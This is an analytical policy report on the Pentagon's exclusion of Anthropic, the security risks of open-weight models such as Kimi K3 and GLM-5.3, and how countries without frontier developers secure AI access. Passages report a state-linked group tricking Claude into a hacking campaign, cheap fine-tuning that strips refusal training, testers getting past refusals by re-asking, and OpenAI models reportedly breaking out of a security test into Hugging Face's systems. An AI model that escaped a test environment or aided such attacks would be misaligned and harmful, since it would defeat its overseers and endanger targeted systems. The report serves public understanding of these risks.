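Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor must now agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress passed the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

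The majority's best textual argument is that section 4713 applies to "any person", whereas the older law requires an adversary. But the majority reads "manipulate" almost without limit. A truck maker that fits a speed limiter also controls how its product operates, and an army that needs to drive faster might object. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe the threats it was worried about.

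Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own decisions on due process. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reports for Law360.

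The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not by itself lift the exclusion.

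### Leverage on both sides

The department's purchases gave it little leverage over Anthropic. Its agreement with the company was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The designation let the department threaten much more revenue, because it also binds companies that sell to the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures as a whole would cost it "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value.

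That estimate comes from a company seeking an injunction, but customers did react. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence.

The order that remains in force is much narrower than what Hegseth announced. For example, a company that writes navigation software for the navy and payroll software for shops would have had to give up Claude altogether or lose its navy contract under Hegseth's post. The section 4713 order bars it from using Claude for the navigation software but not for the payroll software. Complying still takes some work, and The National Law Review advises contractors to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology too.

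The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little, citing its revenue growth between April and June. Lin gave this little weight, because her preliminary injunction of 26 March had already suspended the broad measures. But the section 4713 exclusion stayed in force during those months, after the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it. The court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Anthropic's growth suggests that a large developer with many civilian customers can bear the narrow exclusion, but a start-up that sells mainly to defence contractors would probably have to accept the department's terms.

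The government also needed Anthropic. Hegseth's announcement required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA had begun to use it, even though the NSA is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a risk. The government submitted no evidence to explain this, and different officials may have disagreed. But the government still wanted Anthropic's newest product after banning the company, so it evidently had no equally good alternative, and this helped Anthropic to hold out.

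By late November neither side had got what it wanted. The department did not have a version of Claude without the two limits. Anthropic had kept its limits, but they apply only to its own models. If another developer's model is nearly as good, the department can use that one for surveillance or autonomous weapons with little loss of quality. Such a limit constrains the military only if all the capable developers insist on it, and the others can see from the designation that they may be penalized if they do.

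### Who should set the terms of military use

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the Trump administration's position in the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the brief's argument that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how the country fights. The brief also argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a danger even if it means well.

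Michael said, for example, that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. In a missile attack there may be no time for such a call, and the person answering it would not be elected. Anthropic's limits also reflect the judgement of a few executives, who could change them or sell the company, whereas voters have a way to remove a government that abuses surveillance.

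The case for letting a supplier decline is partly that Anthropic never claimed the right to make military decisions. Amodei accepted that these belong to the department, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not reliable enough for them. A developer knows its model's failures better than most customers do, and an engineer can refuse to certify a bridge for heavy trucks without taking control of transport policy. "Lawful" is also a weak test where the law is out of date. Congress could fix that, but until it does, the department's lawyers are the first to judge what the old laws permit, often in secret.

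These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. An elected government can decide which weapons to build, but it isn't entitled to a particular company's help. A company that refuses to help isn't entitled to a contract either, and both courts accepted that the department may choose a supplier that sets no limits. The question is harder if one company's model is so much better than the rest that the military cannot do without it. Refusing to sell it would then amount to a veto, and the government would have a stronger case for compulsion. It would also have the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to compel suppliers and which does not require calling an American company a security threat.

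## What open-weight models take out of others' control

If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the Pentagon could have removed the two disputed limits itself with a short training run. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China, where DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all release models that anyone can download. American developers mostly publish weaker ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, compared with 150 for GPT-5, the closed model OpenAI released two days later.

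### What a release gives away

People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, so the developer never sees their questions. They can train it further on their own data, compress it to fit on fewer chips, or host it for paying customers in competition with the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, adds that nobody else can change or retire a model that a user holds. The newsletter Interconnects reports that some AI researchers run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own clusters for speed, and like that it stays the same while they work.

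A developer that releases a model's weights also permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban accounts, update safeguards or recall the model. A 2025 attack on about thirty organisations shows how much monitoring can matter. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic detected the campaign because the requests passed through its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own chips, the model's developer would not have seen any of the requests.

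Downloading a model also saves the cost of training it. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is free to download, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 168,000 days on one Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed.

### The chips needed to run a downloaded model

Users still need chips, and for the largest models the amount of memory sets the minimum. Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At 4 bits each and 8 bits to a byte, they take up

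2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone need at least 18 chips (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). Storing the weights at 4 bits reduces quality only slightly, because Moonshot trained K3 for that format, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*. The published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and would need 20 chips.

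In practice a user would rent three servers with eight H100s each, which leaves about 360 gigabytes of memory for the text the model is working on. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the 24 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), but the next token may use different ones, so all the parameters have to stay in memory.

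Many companies could afford this, and so could a well-funded criminal group. Smaller models need much less. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, which even at 8 bits each would fill only half the memory of a single server. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*).

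### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measured the gap in general capability for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the last date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated the best model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

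The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. The criterion matters this much because the scores are imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6's uncertainty range is about 148 to 159, which includes Gemini 3 Pro's score.

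Epoch AI says the gap between open and closed models may be larger than it appears. Open models tend to do worse on tests with unpublished questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed labs also do not always release their best models, as when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

In July 2026, AISI measured the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, which ranged from novice level to tasks that usually require an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

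AISI also let the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025 it had measured gaps of six to ten months.

CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, but likened the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

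| Who measured | What | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best of January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. If Epoch AI counts back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, a lag of six to seven months reaches January or February, so no open model on the index had yet matched Mythos Preview, from April. AISI had warned that its own result did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

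GLM-5.3 did better in Z.ai's own tests. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed only those two at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

An open-weight model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Firefox, for example, is open-source software, so a security fix becomes public before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, with only one click needed from the victim.

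Use of open models is harder to measure. The two-thirds share that Chinese open-weight models had on OpenRouter in July 2026 comes mainly from programmers who want to switch between models. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and businesses that buy access from a developer or a cloud company, two large groups that mostly use closed models. The figures also leave out people who run models on their own chips, but that group is probably too small to offset the other two.

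### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. A week after the launch, the British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August.

One of the tests was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved it, whereas the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

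On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

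The testers called these results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network has no defenders, and K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

The evaluators had also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Ordinary criminals get these models with the safeguards on, so K3 may be more useful to them than a stronger model that refuses to help.

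A test at release also shows only what a model can do before anyone alters it. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and more than doubled its scores on exploitation tests through further training alone, according to the developer's page *GLM-5.3*. Another group with enough chips and skill could train a downloaded model the same way.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as Willison confirmed. The trade publication TechInformed also reported the release. Neither institute has the power to make a Chinese company delay a release.

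### Learning from a competitor's answers

A competitor can copy some of a closed model's ability by training its own model on answers bought from the developer, a method called distillation. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $100,000. That is less than a thousandth of the roughly $139 million in chip rent for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the competitor must first train a capable base model, or it won't gain much from the answers.

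OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of distilling their models, Fortune (2026) reported. To do so, the labs would have had to get around both companies' refusal to serve China. After Moonshot released K3, Americans accused the company of using leading US models to build it, and Washington threatened investigations and sanctions.

In a reply translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second claim has some support, since at least one American cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. But if Chinese labs routinely distil other models, it would be surprising for none of them to have distilled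 the strongest ones.

No one has published a measurement of how much distillation contributed to K3. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse than American models at writing exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of those models refuse many such requests, and a model trained on their outputs cannot learn from answers they don't give. But K3 may simply be a weaker model.

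GLM-5.3's progress does not settle the question either. It came entirely from the later stage of training, where distilled answers would be most useful, but developers can also improve a model at that stage with their own exercises. If GLM-5.3 did beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, as Z.ai claims, imitation of those models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Distillation probably helps Chinese labs follow the frontier more cheaply, but it cannot replace the chips and skills they need to train a base model. Identity checks and limits on suspicious accounts can slow distillation. But once a lab has published a distilled model, the original developer cannot regain control over the abilities that were copied.

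### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

A developer could publish its weights without giving everyone dangerous abilities if safeguards could survive alteration, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten malicious training examples undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. In 2025 AISI found that existing techniques against tampering were insufficient, and that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes.

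Gomes points out that GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that OpenAI let customers train further through its own service. He therefore thinks restricting open weights leaves the basic weakness in place. But OpenAI can inspect the training examples customers send or stop offering the service, while Moonshot can do neither for K3.

AISI hardly needed such methods in its 2026 tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

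Refusal training is easy to undo because the ability it teaches a model to withhold remains in the weights. A developer could instead remove texts on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which should take far more work than reversing a refusal. This approach suits specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen, better than hacking. A model that can repair code can also find its weak points, so it would be hard to remove one skill and keep the other. Z.ai wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up GLM-5.3's later training.

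Gomes wants chips to have built-in safeguards that would keep a signed record of training runs and limit the computing power available to any work without one. That could expose a large secret training run, but removing a model's refusals takes only minutes. A limit low enough to stop that would also restrict students and small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. Gomes acknowledges that the many chips already in use are a further problem.

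### Developers and governments that can still steer open models

A developer's strongest control is the decision whether to publish a model's weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offered Muse Spark, a stronger model from April 2026, only as a service. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Publishing attracts users around the world but reduces revenue, so a developer that has caught up with its competitors may prefer to charge for access.

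An open-weight developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. In August Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while selected security partners tested it in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by publicly warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach those of the best available models. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but its own tests of GPT-5.6-Cyber had shown what a model can do when trained to refuse less.

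Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, and Tech Policy Press infers from their publication that officials did not see them as an unacceptable risk. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, says open releases also serve China's industrial policy. Developers around the world improve the published models, which partly makes up for the chips China cannot buy.

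By July, however, the Commerce Ministry was discussing export controls on AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to register exports of these technologies immediately, while the rules were still a draft. No earlier revision of the list had required this.

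China's draft export controls would cover the weights and source code of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters, took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists these as separate grounds for control, alongside training on "important data" (data whose leak could harm national security or public safety). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* appears to treat such data as a further condition for the 2-trillion-parameter test. K3 exceeds 2 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3, the most capable open hacking model, has less than a sixth of that number, so it would be controlled only if its ranking or another criterion covered it.

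The open-source provisions considerably soften China's draft AI export controls. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that already public technology is exempt and that exports for open-source development would get an automatic licence upon registration. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October.

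The ministry still learns of a release in advance through registration, and a licence that is automatic today can become discretionary later. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop releases, though it is not doing so now. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November.

Under China's draft, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and APIs without an export licence. By contrast, the June order against Anthropic restricted that kind of access. China's draft fits the technology better because a provider can still cut off a service later but cannot withdraw weights it has published.

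Washington has done less about open weights. Even the AI diffusion rule, which the government never enforced, covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The voluntary testing framework that the White House completed in August does not cover open models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a ban on publishing weights would face the same problem as the US restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s. Knowledge of encryption spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the rules. New frontier models are easier to control because training one takes thousands of chips, whereas a skilled programmer could write encryption software from a published description. A government can therefore still block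 the next model from a company on its own territory, as Washington could with OpenAI or Meta but not with Moonshot.

### Hosting services, Nvidia and licences

The US government has power over American companies that distribute Chinese models. Amazon's cloud, for example, offers Z.ai's models. A host that runs a model for its customers can filter requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. Most customers lack the chips to run a model like K3 themselves, so safeguards at the large hosts would cover many of them, though not anyone with 24 H100s and a copy of the model's weights.

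People can download K3's weights from Hugging Face, a website that held more than two million public models by 2025. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web. The site's owner can remove a model, ask users to identify themselves before a download, or decide which models visitors see first. But it cannot delete copies people already have or stop them from putting the files on another site.

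Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep its promise. Every company that runs an open model needs chips, and a wide choice of models reduces Nvidia's dependence on a few large labs and cloud companies. The more likely risk is that Nvidia will favour models that work best on its own hardware. Chinese developers can use open releases to attract software and users to Chinese chips, and Nvidia would lose sales if they succeeded.

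The purchase could also make Hugging Face easier for Washington to influence. Nvidia needs export licences from the Commerce Department for some of its most valuable sales. If officials asked it to remove a Chinese model, Nvidia could lose far more by refusing than an independent Hugging Face would have. There is no public evidence of such a request.

Licence terms mainly affect companies that are easy to sue. Under Moonshot's licence for its earlier model K2, very large businesses only had to display the model's name. K3's stricter licence restricts commercial hosting by companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue, according to the newsletter Roo. This protects Moonshot's income against competition from large cloud companies, but it does little to stop a criminal who has downloaded K3.

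### Open models as a limit on extortion and on safety

For most users, an open model improves the best alternative to a closed one. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from software built on a closed model and would earn nothing without it. The closed model's developer has $10 million of leverage over the company. If an open model would let the company earn $8 million, that leverage falls to $2 million. The open model also limits how much a government could cost the company by ordering the closed model offline.

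Open models were good enough in 2026 to have this effect. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They are also cheaper. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Countries without a frontier developer value open models as insurance for similar reasons, although Beijing may restrict the next generation of Chinese models.

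The same competition limits what safety restrictions can achieve. Suppose a closed lab develops a model in January that can write a new kind of exploit, and withholds this ability from the public. If an open model can do the same in July, defenders have gained six months. Stricter identity checks at the closed lab would add no protection after that. The six months are still valuable if defenders use them to find and repair flaws, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

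Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need them too. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Attackers also already use open models. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

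Gomes warns that restrictions drive users to smuggled chips and unmonitored services. This is a strong argument against suppressing open models altogether, but a weaker one against delaying the release of a few especially dangerous ones. Most businesses want a cheap and dependable model and have little need for one with the latest hacking skills. In the example above, an open model six months older might let the company earn $7 million instead of $8 million. The delay would raise the closed developer's leverage from $2 million to $3 million, still far below $10 million, and give defenders six months to repair software.

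Such a delay works only if every capable open-weight developer also waits. Z.ai waited two weeks in August. If it had waited six months and Moonshot had published an equally capable model in September, Z.ai would have lost users and delayed attackers by only a few weeks.

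## What countries without a frontier developer can do

Most governments have to import the most capable AI models, and American companies own most of the chips that run them.

### Models, data centres and chips

A country can depend on foreigners for the model, for the data centre that runs it and for the chips inside. How quickly it would feel a cut-off depends on which of these it imports:

| What comes from abroad | Who can stop it | How soon users notice | What the country still has |
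|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model, reached online | The developer, its host or their government | Within hours | Its own data and software |
| A data centre on its soil that a foreign company runs | The operator or the operator's government | Minutes to days | The building, the power supply and legal authority over the site |
| Chips that it owns and runs itself | The seller or a government that licenses exports | Years, as the chips age | The chips already installed |

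The June 2026 order was an example of the first kind of cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the legal duty fell on the developer, so customers who reached Claude through a large cloud platform lost access to the two models, as Anthropic's direct customers did. Switching to another cloud company would not have helped them.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to a frontier model is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw at any time. The producing country can also restore access to some countries before others, and ask for something in return. Attackers can still use open-weight models or accounts opened under false names, so a country that loses access may be left without its best defensive tools while attackers keep nearly equivalent ones.

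They concede that the order may have been an aberration, since it ended within weeks and businesses strongly opposed it, but they argue that governments tend to reuse a measure once they have tried it. One case can't show how often this will happen. Still, a hospital or power company has to plan for an outage it could not survive, even if it is unlikely.

### Five remedies

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees of access, much as they do for energy supplies. Countries that produce frontier models would publish their criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt them where possible and offer remedies when they lose access. This would take little beyond diplomatic effort. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued his June order within about a day of hearing of the problem, and no contract with Anthropic could have overridden it. Satellite navigation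 is a discouraging precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its decades-long alliance with the United States. A promise of a few days' notice would be easier to believe than a promise never to restrict a model, and would give users time to switch.

Countries without a frontier developer need models they can run locally if they lose access to foreign ones. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national facility for government and critical infrastructure at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Kimi K3 just fits on 24 H100s, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve it. At about $50,000 per Blackwell chip, $100 million buys 2,000 chips, enough for 31 groups of 64, before paying for buildings and power. That could keep ministries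 and emergency services working, though not a whole economy. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer is suited to this work. It draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

The model on those chips would usually be an open-weight one, a few months behind the best closed models. That is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security logs or deciding which software to patch first. Adapting one to a national language costs less than $10 million. But Beijing could withhold the next generation of Chinese models, and in July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If Washington pressed its allies to follow, its decisions could leave a country without either its American service or its Chinese fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights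 themselves instead of relying on a download site or a hosting company.

American open models are not a safe fallback either. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, lists 25 national model projects that disclose their base model, and 14 of them use Meta's Llama. Meta has since offered a stronger model only as a service.

Small countries can pool their money to buy more chips than any of them could afford alone, but they then have to agree on where to put them. The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI chips each. It received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later it had not issued its formal call for proposals, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate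 data centre in Texas received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December. All five gigafactories together would have fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2. Smaller arrangements may work better, such as the United Arab Emirates' financing of a supercomputer in India.

Building up talent is the slowest remedy, but the others all depend on it, because someone has to judge whether a model is safe to use, adapt it and keep it running. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and a supply of trained staff cost tens of millions of dollars a year. They also cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, so this may be a good time to recruit. Britain shows that talent alone gives a country little control. Google DeepMind began in London, but an American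 company owns it. The UK AI Security Institute helped test Claude Fable 5 before its launch, but British users lost access to the model three days after the launch.

### What a delay costs

Europe's slow start is expensive. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's GB200 chips and applied it to ten countries. The model subtracts the costs of construction, chips, electricity and taxes from revenue over twelve years, then adds the site's estimated value afterwards. They assumed that an hour on one chip initially sells for $10, that customers use 70% of the capacity and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. They discounted future money by about 6% a year after inflation. In the United States, such a data centre is worth roughly $10 billion to its owner.

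Most of the cost of a delay comes from that discount. If everything happens a year later, the loss is roughly

$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ $570 million,

close to the $543 million in the full model. The study gives no figure for a nine-month delay, but the same method does:

$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06^0.75) ≈ $430 million.

In the model, a six-month delay loses $353 million and a twelve-month delay loses $543 million, so the midpoint estimate for nine months is $448 million. That estimate could be off by $100 million because the model discounts by whole years, which makes its results move in jumps. Doubling the price of electricity for the life of the data centre costs about as much as the nine-month delay, $441 million. A company should therefore be willing to pay nearly twice as much for power if it can start nine months sooner. Electricity matters so little because it takes less than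 5% of revenue in the American base case, while the chips, by far the largest expense, cost about the same everywhere.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes 22 months from project approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In the American version of their model, an 18-month delay, the gap between the United States and Germany, costs the operator $877 million. India has offered foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday that could be worth more than half a billion dollars for one such data centre. Approving projects a year faster would be worth about as much to the operator and cost taxpayers far less.

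The paper reports only moderate-to-low confidence in its build times outside the United States, and much of its revenue estimate depends on guesses about future chip prices. It also calls for American allies to build within a coalition led by Washington, and one of its authors advised the US commerce secretary until 2025. The main result is still plausible, since any delay postpones nearly all of the income. But the model measures what a data centre is worth to a company like Microsoft. Faster permits will attract American operators, which gives the host country tax revenue and some legal control but leaves it dependent on those operators.

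### How much governments are building

Governments have also started to pay for AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union as of mid-2026, 41 of them new that year. It covers government-backed projects outside the United States and China that put substantial public money into domestic computing, models or data. About 59% involve infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers.

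Disclosed investment is far less evenly spread than the projects. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of it, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. Other countries' totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. That can pay for a facility that runs open-weight models for the government, but not for a 100-megawatt data centre, which would cost about $4 billion if Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt scales down proportionally.

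Even these totals should be treated with caution, because CNAS adds announced plans to money already spent. It lists a budget of $3.54 billion for a project in Abu Dhabi with just over 4,000 Blackwell chips. The chips would cost about $200 million, so most of the budget must be for other things or for a wider programme.

About half of the infrastructure and model projects disclose an American partner. Some 63% disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those name at least one American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of infrastructure and model projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since the spring.

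### Who controls a data centre in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion. A department of the emirate's government sponsors and owns it. The Emirati company G42 provides the infrastructure, and the American company Oracle supplies and operates the cloud service. Government data stays in the emirate.

Washington can influence whether the site gets more chips. A government project may well qualify for the UAE exemption in the November 2026 export rules, but the Commerce Department can change that exemption.

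Oracle has more immediate power. It runs the service day to day and, as an American company, would have to obey a US order to stop. Abu Dhabi would still have the chips but would need its own engineers and replacement software to use them.

The host government has powers that a customer abroad lacks. It can inspect the site, tax the operator and enforce its own data rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a company that has sunk money into a country is easier to regulate than one that serves it from another continent. In a serious dispute, the government could take over the building, but it would then struggle to attract another foreign operator.

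None of the three can guarantee the site's physical safety. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. It has also threatened Stargate UAE, a much larger site for OpenAI. After the fighting began, war insurance in the Gulf cost $5 million for $100 million of cover by one estimate, 19 times the earlier price. In the Carnegie model, the UAE ranks first of the ten countries when the war is left out, but would fall to sixth if a long conflict delayed construction by a year and raised costs.

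### Leverage of their own

Several countries without a frontier developer control something that frontier developers need. The Netherlands has ASML and its EUV lithography machines. At the US government's urging, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping them to China since 2019, and this still holds back Chinese chipmaking. Using this leverage against the United States would be much harder. ASML makes part of its EUV machines in California, and TSMC could go on printing chips, perhaps for years, with the machines it already has.

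Taiwan could do damage faster, because American labs need a constant flow of new chips from TSMC. But it is unlikely to threaten the United States, which it relies on for weapons. It has tried chip controls on a weaker country. In September 2025, during a dispute over the status of its office in South Africa, Taiwan announced that many chip exports to that country would need prior approval. It suspended the plan within days to allow talks.

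South Korea's memory makers have mainly used their position to charge more. The US government has used part of their leverage for its own purposes since December 2024, when its export rules began restricting sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in Korea.

The Gulf states have bargained most openly, offering energy and capital. The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since 2024, at home and abroad, and agreed with Washington on a five-gigawatt AI campus. It got chips that other countries could not easily get, and in return accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, which gave Washington a say in its foreign policy.

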